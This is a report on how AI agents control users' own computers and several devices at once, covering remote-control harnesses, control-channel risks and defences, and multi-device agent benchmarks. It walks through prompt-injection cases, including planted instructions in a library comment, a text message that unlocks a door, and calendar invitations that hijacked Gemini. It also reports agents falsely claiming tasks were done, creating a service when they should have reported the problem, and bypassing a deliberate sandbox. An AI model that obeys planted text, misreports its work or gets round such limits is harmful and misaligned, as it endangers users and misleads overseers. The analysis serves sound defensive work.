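The virtual machine's greatest advantage is that it limits what a hijacked agent can reach. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise ties the harm from a prompt injection to the agent's access. It recommends considering whether an agent needs private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. An agent on Cursor's default settings has all three, as does one on an open laptop. Restricting the network limits outside communication, but even in Cursor's strictest mode the agent can reach code-hosting services.

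The laptop does best on custody, which Cursor's comparison leaves out. The laptop's weaknesses are also easier to fix than Cursor implies. Cursor's own desktop agent has a sandbox with a list of approved addresses, and a developer can keep production passwords off the machine. With a Cloud Agent, the customer cannot remove the snapshot from Cursor's servers before it expires.

Cursor is therefore right that the risks are different, but too confident that they are never worse. A freelancer who lets an agent run unsupervised on a computer that holds personal passwords and client files would probably be safer with the virtual machine, even on its default settings. A company that already sandboxes its developers' agents and watches its own network has less to gain, and would give another company a copy of its code.

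## What are the risks of letting a remote harness control the user's own machine?

An agent that acts on the user's own computer may reach personal files, signed-in websites and the home or office network, which a fresh cloud machine would not give it. The user doesn't have to copy their working environment to a provider, but whatever the agent reads still goes there. In some products the agent loop runs on the provider's servers, while in others it runs on the computer and a phone only sends it messages. Both designs can work without opening the user's firewall, but a stolen account or a break-in at the provider could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

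### How a command reaches the laptop

A user on a train might use Cursor's My Machines to have an agent fix a failing test on their laptop at home. The command travels over a control channel, the connection that carries commands and results between a harness, its devices and its user.

1. **Pairing.** Before leaving, the user signs in to Cursor on the laptop and starts the worker under a name such as `my-devbox`. Cursor links the machine to the user's account and records which repository it holds.
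2. **Connection.** The worker opens an encrypted connection from the laptop to Cursor's servers and keeps it open.
3. **Request.** The user types `@Cursor worker=my-devbox fix the failing test` into Slack. Cursor checks that the machine belongs to the person who sent the message and that the name and repository match.
4. **Delivery.** Cursor's harness queries the model, which requests a test run, and sends that tool call down the open connection.
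5. **Execution.** The worker runs the test on the laptop, with the laptop's own files, credentials and network access.
6. **Return.** The worker sends the output back to Cursor, and the harness includes it in the next request to the model.

Steps four to six repeat until the task ends.

A home router or company firewall normally refuses connections that start outside, but it lets a computer inside start one and receive replies. Because the worker starts the connection, the laptop needs no open port (one where a program accepts incoming connections), and an attacker who scans the internet finds nothing to connect to. Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines* says that Cursor "never connects into your network". This is true in the sense that Cursor doesn't start the connection, but commands still enter the network over it.

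The user therefore has to trust the relay, the server that passes commands along. If an intruder on Cursor's servers inserted a command, the worker would have no obvious way to tell it apart from one that served the user's request. An attacker who took over the user's account could instruct the agent without breaking into Cursor's servers.

Linked accounts increase this risk. A My Machines worker can receive tasks from Slack, GitHub and the work tracker Linear. On GitHub, Cursor accepts a request only if the commenter is trusted on the repository and owns the target machine through a linked account. This check prevents a stranger from starting a run with a comment, but it wouldn't stop someone who had hijacked the user's GitHub account.

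### When the computer accepts calls from outside

Some people would rather not depend on a company's relay. One alternative is OpenClaw, an agent that people can run themselves. Willison describes control of a personal device from a phone as one of its big selling points. Without a relay, a self-run agent usually receives messages through a gateway, a program that waits for them and passes them to the agent. The easiest way to make a gateway reachable from a phone is to open it to the internet, but then anyone else can reach it too.

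Automated scanners constantly search the internet for open ports. If a gateway requires no password, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders. Even with a password, a flaw in the login code could let an attacker in. The gateway accepts the attacker's messages as the owner's, so the attacker doesn't need a prompt injection.

The usual fix is to make the gateway accept connections only from the computer it runs on, and to reach that computer through a private network or an outbound relay. The gateway should still require a key, because a web page open in the user's browser can also send requests from that computer. An owner who discovers that a gateway was open should replace every credential the agent could read.

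### A remote loop or a window onto a local one

With Claude Code's Remote Control, the harness on the user's computer registers with Anthropic and checks for new messages over outbound connections. If the user sends "now run the other tests" from their phone, the local harness adds it to the conversation. A line that would run directly as a shell command if typed at the computer's keyboard goes to the model as an ordinary message when sent from the phone. GitHub's *Remote control CLI sessions on web and mobile in public preview* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, which streams the session to GitHub so the user can open it on another device with a link or QR code.

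If the loop runs locally, its checks do too, so the local harness should reject a command that its settings forbid, even if an intruder at the relay requests it. If the loop runs remotely, the intruder could send the tool call straight to the device client, and only that client's own limits and the operating system's permissions could block it.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a local harness still carries out tool calls from a model on the provider's servers. An intruder who controlled the model's responses could therefore request harmful actions without using Remote Control. The phone can also answer permission prompts and change some of the harness's settings, so an intruder posing as the phone could try to loosen the checks before requesting anything dangerous.

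Even when the agent loop runs locally, the session log may leave the computer. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers to keep the user's devices in sync. Organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement can't enable Remote Control.

Cursor's July version of Remote Control confused some users because its agent loop ran in the cloud. In the thread */remote-control command missing on latest Cursor*, a user called serg had expected "merely a proxy to my local agent". A reply on Cursor's behalf explained that the phone connected to a copy of the session in the cloud. The thread concerns a build dated June 27, so the feature probably appeared before July 28, the date Product Compass gives.

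The July version required the user to hand over each session and to let Cursor store data in its cloud. The October version keeps the loop local. The phone app lists the computers on the user's account, and the user taps one and then approves the pairing on that computer. Cursor turns the feature on by default for everyone except Enterprise organisations, so more computers can receive pairing requests, but someone who has stolen only the user's password still needs an approval on the computer.

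Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Cowork. In March, Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced that Claude could point, click and navigate on a user's screen, and that users could assign such tasks from a phone through Dispatch. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, as of August, Dispatch ran these tasks on the desktop computer, which had to stay awake. But since October 6, new Cowork tasks that Pro and Max users start on the desktop have run on Anthropic's servers. Cursor announced its local version of Remote Control the same day.

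Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that these cloud tasks reach the user's computer through the desktop app, and that the agent can open only folders the user has connected. Any local file it opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. If the app is closed, the task can continue in the cloud but can't reach the computer. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a switch for running new tasks locally, but users of the newer app that combines chat and Cowork don't have it.

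The table compares how these products let a user in from another device.

| Product | Where the loop runs | How another device gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI remote sessions (GitHub) | User's computer | A link or QR code; only the user who started the session can view it |
| Claude Code Remote Control (Anthropic) | User's computer | The user's account, plus an enrolled device if the user or organisation requires one |
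| Remote Control, July version (Cursor) | Cursor's cloud | The account that owns the session |
| Remote Control, October version (Cursor) | User's computer | The user's account and an approval on the computer |
| Cowork cloud sessions (Anthropic) | Anthropic's servers | The user's account, plus an enrolled device for computer access if required |

### What the agent can reach on a personal computer

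Dispatch's instructions warn that phone messages can lead to actions on "everything on your desktop", including files, connected services and applications. Anthropic advises users to enable Dispatch only if they are comfortable with what the agents could do, "not just what you intend them to do". This is sensible because an attacker who plants an instruction can use any access the agent has, even access the task doesn't need.

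Signed-in websites are probably the most serious added risk. Suppose the agent fixing the test can also use the browser, and the comment planted in the downloaded library contains an instruction to open the user's email and forward the latest message. The agent needs no password because the browser is already signed in, whereas on a fresh cloud machine it would reach only a login page. The vaults and placeholders described earlier don't help, because they protect keys that programs send, not sessions that are already open.

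Letting an agent control the user's own machine can also expose the local network. Home and office networks often contain printers, shared drives and test databases with weak passwords or none, because their owners assume that only trusted people can connect. An agent working through My Machines has the same network access as the laptop. This is useful if the failing test needs an internal database, but it also lets a hijacked agent look for other machines. Cowork's cloud environment can't reach the user's network directly, but the agent may reach it through extensions that run on the user's computer, which have the same permissions as any other program there.

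Anthropic notes that Cowork's list of permitted outside addresses does not apply to web searches, the tool for fetching web pages, or MCP tools, including the one that controls Chrome. A user who restricts the agent's code to a few sites could therefore wrongly assume that its browser is restricted too.

The user also has to clean up after an attack, because users of My Machines are responsible for wiping old state and repairing the environment. If a hijacked agent installs a program that starts whenever the laptop does, closing the session won't remove it.

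Unattended work adds to all these risks. Cowork's scheduled tasks once ran only when the computer was awake, but now they run on Anthropic's servers. If the desktop app is open when a task starts, the agent can work in the connected folders while the user is out. Closing the app before leaving prevents this, but also prevents any task that needs a local file.

### What the user avoids copying

The main benefit is that the agent can use an environment that already works, so nobody has to rebuild it in the cloud. The agent can also run programs that need a Mac or a particular graphics processor.

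The provider also receives less data with My Machines than with a cloud machine. Suppose a project takes up 2 GB and the agent reads 20 files totalling 400 KB. A cloud machine would need a copy of the whole project, and a saved snapshot could keep that copy for months. With My Machines, Cursor would receive the 400 KB and the output of the agent's commands, and the rest of the project would stay on the laptop.

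Cursor tells customers that their secrets stay on their machine, but this is true only if no tool result contains a secret. If the agent opens a settings file containing a database password, the worker sends the text to Cursor like any other output. Users who choose this arrangement for privacy should keep passwords out of the project folder.

Cursor recommends its own cloud machines to most teams and says they meet the needs of over 80% of its customers. Cursor sells both options, so the figure isn't obviously self-serving, but the company doesn't explain how it was calculated. The other option, My Machines, makes most sense when a task depends on something hard to move, such as special hardware or a large set of local files.

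### Which defence stops which attack

A device-bound key stops someone who has copied a signed-in session but doesn't have the user's phone. The phone keeps a private key, and the provider stores the matching public key. When the phone connects, it signs a fresh challenge with the private key, and the provider checks the signature, which a thief can't produce from another device.

Anthropic offers this protection in a beta feature called Trusted Devices, which is off by default. It requires an enrolled device and a sign-in no more than 18 hours old. A user can renew an old sign-in with a face or fingerprint check. If the user signs in at 8 a.m. and someone steals the unlocked phone at noon, the thief could have access until 2 a.m. without facing another check. Removing the phone from the account cuts off its access immediately. Turning on Trusted Devices doesn't protect sessions already running,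 so an organisation should restart them.

Trusted Devices allows enrolment only shortly after a full sign-in. This keeps out a thief who has copied a browser session, but a thief who can complete the full sign-in could presumably enrol their own device. Cursor's October design protects better against this because someone has to approve the new pairing on the computer. Using both would be more secure than using either alone.

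Short-lived credentials can't be reused after they expire, which limits the harm if someone steals them. A My Machines worker can sign in with a personal API key or with a short-lived token for one user, which other software can renew while the worker runs. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for Remote Control, each for one purpose, and doesn't let its long-lived tokens open these sessions. Short-lived credentials don't stop an attacker who is still on the computer and can read each new one as it arrives.

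A separate operating-system account limits what a hijacked agent can read. The user creates a second account without administrator rights and runs the device client there. If file permissions are set correctly, the operating system blocks the agent from opening the user's personal documents, SSH keys or browser data, even if the agent follows the planted comment. The agent can still use the network, and a flaw in the operating system could let it reach files outside the account. The second account also needs its own copy of the project and its own tools, so the user loses some of the convenience of working on the same machine. For an agent that only edits code and runs tests, the protection is usually worth the inconvenience.

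Permission for each application gives the user finer control over an agent that uses the screen than permission for the whole screen. On a Mac, Cursor's worker can't click or take screenshots until the user starts it with the option that allows this and grants two system permissions, which cover the whole screen. Cowork asks before the agent uses each application. This can keep an agent that is editing a spreadsheet out of a banking app, but a link the agent clicks will open even in an application the agent has no permission to use. Permission for the browser also gives broad access, because one browser may hold the user's email, bank and work accounts. A separate browser profile with only the necessary accounts would reduce that risk.

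A downloaded repository could also contain malicious settings that put the user's session online. Claude Code prevents this by ignoring project settings that would turn on automatic Remote Control, though it applies those that turn it off.

End-to-end encryption protects against a relay that reads or alters messages. Only the devices at each end have the keys, so an intruder at the relay could delay or block messages but not read them or forge new ones. Anthropic's Remote Control instead uses ordinary web encryption, which protects messages on their way to the company's servers, where the company can read them.

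In February, LM Studio (2026), which makes software for running models on a personal computer, worked with Tailscale, a private-networking company, to introduce LM Link, an end-to-end encrypted service that lets a laptop run a model on the user's more powerful desktop. According to LM Studio's *Add a Device*, the user installs the software on each device and enables LM Link, and the devices then connect automatically. As described there, LM Link carries requests to a model, not commands to control a computer, but the same kind of encryption could protect messages between a phone and a local harness.

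End-to-end encryption can't hide a remote loop's work from the provider, because the provider's harness is one of the endpoints and has to read each tool result before it can query the model. With a local loop, the model's provider still reads each request unless the user runs the model on their own hardware, as LM Link allows.

Encryption also doesn't help when an attacker controls what happens at an endpoint. If the planted comment causes the model to issue a command that sends the user's files elsewhere, the harness encrypts the command correctly and the laptop has no basis for rejecting it. Malware on an unlocked phone could also type an instruction into the agent's app, which would encrypt and deliver it as if the user had written it.

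## How does one agent operate several devices, and how often does it succeed?

An agent operating several devices must choose both a device and an action at each step, and it succeeds only if every device ends up in the right state. Published success rates vary widely. UFO3, Microsoft's research system, completed 70.9% of the tasks in its developers' own test, which was mostly server administration. In another team's test with phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home, it completed 12.5%, the best result of five systems. Most failed runs there ended with the agent wrongly declaring the task complete, so users need to check the devices themselves.

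### Choosing a device as well as an action

On a single laptop, the agent only has to choose what to do next. In the earlier example of a repair that involves a Linux server, a Mac and a phone, it also has to choose where to act. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *DevicesWorld*, write this double choice as:

(dₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | g, Oₜ, Hₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, O is what the agent can currently observe on the devices, and H is the history of earlier observations, actions and results. The agent uses its decision rule π to choose a device d and an action a for step t based on these. The available actions depend on the device. For example, an agent can tap a button on a phone, but not on a server that offers only a command line.

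When the run ends, a checking program inspects the final state of all the devices together. The score y is 1 if every required condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the partial score ρ is the share of conditions that hold. If the test now passes on both the server and the Mac but the result never reached the phone, ρ is two thirds and y is 0. Scoring y this way is strict, but the user asked for all three conditions to be met.

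Tasks that span several devices are harder than equally long tasks on one machine, partly because each device gives the agent different kinds of information. A phone provides a screenshot and a list of buttons, while a Linux machine also provides files and command output. In Li and colleagues' test, the agent has to query the smart home to learn its state. The agent also has to remember which device each piece of information came from and on which device to use it.

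*Unified Agent* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which the agent has less information. It receives the user's words and one view at a time from a single device's camera, and must work out which device the user is addressing and which, if any, should respond. The agent keeps a short record of what it has learned, because the original evidence may no longer be in view when the user makes a later request.

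Few benchmarks have tested agents on tasks that span devices. An early one, CRAB, released in 2025, covered desktop computers and phones, but only 18 of its tasks crossed devices and it did not model realistic file transfers, according to *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *JarvisGUI* introduces a benchmark that builds long tasks automatically by joining short ones, so that a file produced in one step can become the input for another. The benchmark has 50 tasks with linked steps on one platform, 50 with unlinked steps across platforms, and 50 with linked steps across platforms, which helps separate the difficulty of changing devices from the difficulty of a long task. The paper reports a wide gap between open-source agents' performance on one device and their performance across several.

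### How UFO3 divides the work

A single agent loop can choose every device and action, but *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides these choices among several loops. A central planner breaks the user's request into smaller tasks and assigns each one to a suitable device, using profiles that list each device's operating system, hardware and tools. Device agents then work out how to do the tasks.

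Each device agent has one part that queries a model and chooses commands, and a device client that only carries them out. The planner can therefore ask the Windows agent to record some errors in a spreadsheet without knowing which buttons to click.

The planner writes its plan as a task graph. Each task has a description, an assigned device and a status, and a link between two tasks means one has to wait for the other. A link can require the earlier task to succeed, to finish with any result, or to meet some other condition. The graph can't contain loops, because tasks that waited for each other would never start.

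Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five tasks across Linux, Windows and mobile devices. The table uses their devices and links, but the jobs and times are invented.

| Task | Device | Job | Waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First Linux machine | Run the failing test and collect the errors | Nothing | 40 s |
| B | Second Linux machine | Measure how long the other tests take | Nothing | 60 s |
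| C | Windows PC | Put the errors in a spreadsheet | A | 30 s |
| D | Windows PC | Write a report on the errors and times | B and C | 20 s |
| E | Phone | Send the report to a colleague | C and D, both successful | 10 s |

UFO3 starts A and B at once because neither depends on another task. C begins when A finishes at 40 seconds and ends at 70. B has finished by then, so D runs from 70 to 90 seconds and E from 90 to 100. The five tasks would take 160 seconds if run one after another. More machines could not reduce the time below 100 seconds, because A, C, D and E must run in that order.

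The link from C to E stops E from sending a report without the spreadsheet if C fails. E already waits for C through D, but if D only needs C to finish, whether or not it succeeds, D can still write that report.

### Changing the plan during the run

When a task finishes or fails, the planner reviews the graph and can add, remove or rewrite tasks that have not started. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it made an average of 5.91 changes per request, of which 5.20 were rewrites of existing tasks. The planner mostly used these changes to pass results to later tasks, for example by adding a collected log to the instructions for a report. It rarely changed the structure of the plan.

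UFO3 uses a lock to keep devices from following outdated instructions while the planner edits the plan. Suppose task A shows that the test fails because a library is missing, and the planner starts changing C so that it records the library's name instead of a list of errors. Under the original plan, C could start as soon as A finished, so without the lock, UFO3 could send the old instruction to the Windows PC before the planner had finished rewriting it.

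1. A finishes, and UFO3 stops assigning new tasks. B keeps running.
2. The planner queries its model and proposes a new version of C. If B finishes in the meantime, UFO3 puts that result in a queue.
3. UFO3 checks the edited graph. The graph must have no loops, each task may have only one device at a time, and the edit may not change tasks that are running or have ended.
4. UFO3 adds B's result to the graph and lets the planner respond to it as well.
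5. UFO3 releases the lock and sends the new version of C to the Windows PC.

The lock adds delay because no device can start a new task during an edit, even a task that the planner leaves unchanged. An edit took about 8 to 12 seconds on average, so C in the example would start at about 50 seconds instead of 40. UFO3 limits the delay by handling results that arrive close together in one round of edits. Zhang and colleagues support the lock with a formal model and a proof sketch, but these cover only the consistency of the graph. They address whether the devices work from the current plan, not whether that plan is good.

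### UFO3's test by its own developers

Zhang and colleagues tested UFO3 on 55 tasks using one Windows desktop and four Linux machines. UFO3 has an agent for Android phones, but the test didn't include any phones. Five volunteers proposed the tasks, which included collecting logs, restarting services and running machine-learning jobs. Five of the tasks were impossible, and the system passed those by recognising that they couldn't be done.

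UFO3 completed 83.3% of the subtasks and 39 of the 55 tasks (70.9%). The published percentages correspond to 13 of 18 easy tasks and 12 of 18 hard ones, but the test is too small to show how much a task's difficulty affects success.

Based on the reported times, an average request seems to have involved about six subtasks. If each of six subtasks had an independent 83.3% chance of success, only about a third of the requests would have succeeded completely. The actual rate was about twice that, so the failures were probably concentrated in a minority of the requests. Part of the gap may also exist because a language model rated the subtasks, while the volunteers judged the final results of the requests they had written.

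Some failures came from UFO3's design. Its control channel carries only text, and the machines could not always contact each other directly, so tasks that moved files between them sometimes failed. In another case, the user asked UFO3 to start a service on every Linux machine. The service did not exist, and the agent created it when it should have reported the problem. The Windows agent succeeded less often because it had to work through graphical interfaces.

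UFO3 saved time by running tasks in parallel. An average request took 243.7 seconds from start to finish, while the planning and device work added up to 352.5 seconds, so the overlap saved 31%. Zhang and colleagues call the larger figure a sequential baseline, but they got it by adding up the parts of the same runs, not by timing a separate agent that worked through the tasks in order. Such an agent might have needed less planning, so UFO3's advantage over a simpler design could be smaller than 31%.

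Zhang and colleagues also disconnected machines on purpose. They gave UFO3 a single request, to run a long script on three Linux machines at once and record the running times in Notepad on the Windows PC.

- In the first scenario, one Linux machine disconnected but came back before the end. UFO3 marked its task as failed, created a replacement task and completed the report.
- In the second, the same machine stayed offline. The retry failed too, so UFO3 recorded the results from the other two machines and noted the failure in the report.
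- In the third, all three Linux machines stayed offline. UFO3 stopped after its retries failed and reported that the request had failed, without inventing any times.

UFO3 responded sensibly each time, but three scenarios using one request are too few to show how reliably it would do so. In the first two, it retried the task on the same machine, so the experiment did not test whether it can move work to another device, although Zhang and colleagues list this among its abilities. They also did not disconnect the planner, and UFO3's device agents are designed to abandon their tasks if that happens. Finally, the script was safe to repeat, unlike the email in the earlier crash example.

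### DevicesWorld and its much lower scores

Li and colleagues' benchmark, DevicesWorld, contains 6,140 tasks on Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home, with up to four devices per task. In one task, the agent reads a verification code on one phone and a contact's details on another, then submits both in a web form on a Linux machine. Language models helped write the tasks, and automatic checks and trial runs then removed those with missing information or faulty scoring.

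In July 2026, Li and colleagues published results for five systems on a fixed selection of these tasks. Four were models that chose devices and actions directly, and the fifth was UFO3 running GPT-5.5. Each run could take at most 50 steps. In the table, false claims are all the runs that neither succeeded nor hit a limit.

| System | Succeeded | Ran out of steps or time | Wrongly declared the task complete | Tokens per task |
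|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO3 with GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 278,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 22.0% | 66.0% | 413,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 33.5% | 54.5% | 406,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 35.0% | 54.5% | 561,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 56.0% | 34.5% | 606,000 |

The ranking of the systems means little. Li and colleagues do not say how many tasks were in the selection, but all the percentages fit a set of 200. If that is right, UFO3 beat GPT-5.5 by a single task. UFO3 had a lower average partial score, 0.212 against 0.262. No system completed any task that combined a phone, a Linux machine and the smart home.

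These scores are for models available by July 2026, and newer models could do considerably better. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark from November, covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. It comes out in waves of 300 tasks, with each new version harder than the last. A good score across these platforms would not by itself show that the problem in DevicesWorld had been solved, because an agent could do well on each platform separately and still be unable to combine them in one task.

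### How the runs failed

Of the failed runs, 58.3% ended with a false claim that the task was complete, and the other 41.7% ran out of steps or time. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, fewer than one in five such claims were true.

More steps would have helped only some of the runs. GPT-5.5 made a false claim in 66% of all its runs, so even if extra steps had made every run that hit a limit succeed, its success rate would have risen only to 34%.

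In 45.1% of the false completions, the agent produced the required file, message or setting but got its contents wrong, for example by leaving fields out of a spreadsheet. In another 25.7%, it worked on all the devices but left conditions unmet on at least two of them. In the rest, it skipped part of the task, put the result in the wrong place, or never confirmed that a save or send had worked.

In the runs that reached a limit, the agent usually got stuck on one step. In 44.6% of these runs, it never got the information it needed, such as an appointment time in the phone's calendar. In 34.9%, it had the information but could not carry out the next operation, such as saving a note. In the remaining 20.5%, it failed to recover from an explicit error, often because it kept trying small variations of the same action.

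Li and colleagues warn against attributing all of these failures to poor coordination. An agent that cannot find an appointment in a calendar app would have the same trouble using only the phone. At most about 21% of the failed runs fall into the two categories that most clearly involve several devices: unmet conditions on more than one device, and results in the wrong place. This figure is a rough guide, because other categories include some cross-device mistakes, such as commands sent to the wrong device. To measure the added difficulty properly, researchers would have to give the same agents the same steps on one device and then across several.

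An ordinary interface failure does more damage when another device depends on the result. In one task, an agent had read a policy and a spreadsheet on the Linux machine but could not get the correct time from the phone's calendar, so it never started updating the Linux file.

The test's harness may have caused some failures too. It gave the four direct models a text history of only the last ten steps, while their runs averaged between 22 and 34 steps. For example, if a model read a verification code at step 5, the harness would have dropped that step from the history well before step 20. The model could then use the code only if it had repeated it in the meantime or could still see it on a screen.

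Li and colleagues recommend that agents keep an explicit record of each device's role, the information found so far and the work still to do. They also recommend that the agent check every output on every device before it stops. They have not tested these remedies, but the final check seems especially worthwhile given the number of false claims. An ordinary program should run this check where possible, since the agent that made a mistake may also overlook it.

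### Why UFO3 scored 70.9% in one test and 12.5% in the other

The two tests of UFO3 differed in almost every respect.

| | UFO3's own test | DevicesWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 55, mostly server administration | A selection from 6,140, including phone apps, documents and home automation |
| Devices | One Windows desktop and four Linux machines | Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home |
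| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Connection to the devices | UFO3's own device agents | An adapter that converted UFO3's outputs |
| Judge of success | The volunteers who proposed the tasks | Programs that checked every required condition |

Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The model is an unlikely cause, because UFO3 did worse in the test that used the newer one. The adapter may have lost some details, but it probably isn't the main cause either, because GPT-5.5 scored almost the same without UFO3 or the adapter.

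The tasks, devices and scoring are therefore more likely causes. UFO3's Linux agent types commands and reads their output, which is much simpler than finding the right control on a phone's screen. Even within UFO3's own test, the system completed every data-processing subtask but only 64.2% of browsing subtasks. Scoring may also have mattered, because a person might accept a report with a missing field when a program would reject it.

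UFO3's test is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to maintain a few servers, though it is small and UFO3's developers ran it. DevicesWorld is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to combine phone apps, documents and household devices. In that case, it would be safer to give the agent one device at a time and check the result before starting on the next device.

### When a method fails but the device still works

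When a command fails, the agent may still be able to complete the task on the same device by another method. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Cross-Device Execution Through Stateful Control*, distinguish whether a device can do a task from whether a particular method can. The method might be a command line, a graphical interface or an API, which is a set of structured requests that a program accepts. A device is unsuitable only when none of its methods, alone or in combination, can complete the task. For example, if an agent cannot send a message through a phone's API because its login has expired, it may still be able to send the message by tapping through the app. If the phone has no network connection, no method on that phone will work, and the agent needs another device.

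Yao and colleagues built a system called OctoNest around this distinction. Each device has an agent that tries the available methods and switches when one fails. If it runs out of options, it sends a central orchestrator a report of what happened, and the orchestrator can change the plan or move the task to another device. The orchestrator is not allowed to override the user's instructions about which device to use.

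Yao and colleagues tested OctoNest with 23 tasks on two Linux and two Android devices. They turned these tasks into 158 cases by making some methods or devices unavailable. A run counted as perfect only if the agent completed every required step correctly on a permitted device. They also extended UFO3 so that it could use all three methods.

| Condition | Perfect runs, OctoNest | Perfect runs, extended UFO3 |
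|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| A method blocked | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| A device blocked | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Both | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| All cases | 41.1% | 22.8% |

Blocking a method did not lower OctoNest's score, which suggests that its device agents usually found another way. Blocking a device hurt performance much more. When that happened, UFO3 chose the right replacement slightly more often than OctoNest, but it also failed more often to finish the work there. It sometimes gave the new device instructions that were too broad or picked an unsuitable method.

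OctoNest leads UFO3 by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 29. It used about 9% more tokens per run, but because it succeeded more often, its total token use divided by its number of perfect runs was about 40% lower.

Yao and colleagues then removed parts of OctoNest and tested it again on 82 of the cases. The full system had a perfect run in 43.9% of them. The rate fell to 14.6% when the device agent could not revise its first choice of method or instructions, and to 22.0% when the orchestrator could not change the plan. These results support Li and colleagues' view that agents need to change their plans when something fails.

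Detailed error reports also helped. In another version, the device agents told the orchestrator that a task had failed but not why, and the success rate fell to 30.5%. After a failure, the orchestrator moved the task to another device about half the time and otherwise retried it on the same one, which suggests that it had trouble telling whether the device or the method was at fault.

UFO3's results also depended on the methods it could use. With APIs alone, it met 59% of the final conditions but had no perfect runs, because the APIs covered only part of the work. With the graphical interface alone, 10.1% of its runs were perfect, and with all three methods, 22.8% were. CRAB's older design, in which one main agent plans the work and chooses the actions on every device, had no perfect runs with either of the two methods tested.

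OctoNest's developers also created this benchmark, and several of them worked on DevicesWorld, so a test by another group would be more convincing. But UFO3 had the same three methods in the main comparison, so access to more methods can't explain OctoNest's lead.

Switching methods can also bypass a restriction that someone set on purpose. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, the command line's read-only sandbox blocks a file change that the graphical interface allows. Using the graphical interface is a good solution if the sandbox is read-only because of a fault, but the agent should stop and ask if the owner made it read-only to protect the files. The error message could be the same in both cases, so the harness needs a separate record of which limits are deliberate.

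## How far can one attack or error spread when an agent controls several devices?

An attack can spread to every device a hijacked agent is allowed to control, even when the devices are not connected to each other. A mistake can spread the same way if the agent acts on it across several devices. In 2025, researchers used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open windows and turn on a boiler. Two research systems from 2026, HearthNet and ADF-EA, check commands before they reach a device. Both stopped outdated or unsuitable commands in small tests, but neither team tested its system against an attacker. Limiting what each agent can control is therefore still the more dependable protection.

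### How a text message can unlock a door

Suppose one agent manages a user's phone, laptop and front-door lock. The phone cannot send commands to the lock, and a firewall may keep the two on separate networks. But when the agent reads a text message on the phone, the harness adds the message to the model's context, next to the user's requests and a list of tools, one of which unlocks the door. If the message contains a planted instruction and the model follows it, the harness sends the lock a valid unlock command.

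The firewall cannot prevent this, because nothing passes directly from the phone to the lock. Private data can spread in the same way if the agent reads a file on the laptop and sends it in a message from the phone. If each device had its own agent, the planted message could still hijack the phone's agent, but that agent would have no tool for the lock and no access to the laptop's files.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that a mistaken or hijacked agent can read, change or send. Connecting another device to a shared agent enlarges the blast radius and often gives attackers another place to plant text for the agent to read.

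### Five devices with a 1% risk each

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that, over some period, each of five devices has a 1% chance of containing text that hijacks the agent reading it. Each device is worth V to its owner, and a hijacked agent destroys the full value of every device it controls.

With five separate agents, the owner has a 1% chance of losing each device. The expected loss is 5 × 0.01 × V, or 0.05V.

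If one agent controls all five devices, text planted on any of them can hijack it, and the owner then loses all five. The chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so the expected loss is 0.049 × 5V, or about 0.245V.

The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 4.9% whether the devices have separate agents or share one. With a shared agent, however, the owner loses five devices to a successful attack instead of one. The gap grows with the number of devices. With ten, the expected losses are 0.10V for separate agents and about 0.96V for a shared one.

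Per-device permissions lower the expected loss. If the shared agent reads all five devices but can change only two, it falls to 0.049 × 2V, or 0.098V. Limiting what the agent reads helps about as much. If the agent controls all five devices but reads text from only two, it has a 1.99% chance of being hijacked, and the expected loss is about 0.10V.

The model assumes that the five risks are independent, which affects only the shared agent's expected loss. If the same invitation appears on every device, either all five carry the attack or none does. The shared agent then has a 1% chance of being hijacked, and both arrangements have an expected loss of 0.05V. If no two devices ever carry attacks in the same period, the shared agent's expected loss is 0.25V, so 0.245V is near the top of the possible range.

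Assuming total loss usually overstates the damage, because an attacker may want only one thing and the owner may notice in time. But it can understate the damage when devices are worth more to a thief together than separately, such as a laptop that stores a bank password and a phone that receives the bank's login codes.

Separate agents keep the expected loss at 0.05V only if they don't trust each other's messages. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can spread an attack to other agents that trust it. If each hijacked agent in the example had a 50% chance of passing the attack directly to each of the others, the expected loss would rise to about 0.15V.

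### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that an attack can spread from a user's calendar to devices in their home. They tested Gemini's web app, its phone app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts, and reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attack began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

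Gemini already had a barrier against this kind of spread. A central orchestrator assigned work to smaller agents for the calendar, the home and other services. The smaller agents could not start one another, and each kept its own context private. However, the calendar agent had to send the orchestrator the list of meetings, which included the planted text. The orchestrator could start the home agent, and did so after the user's next routine reply.

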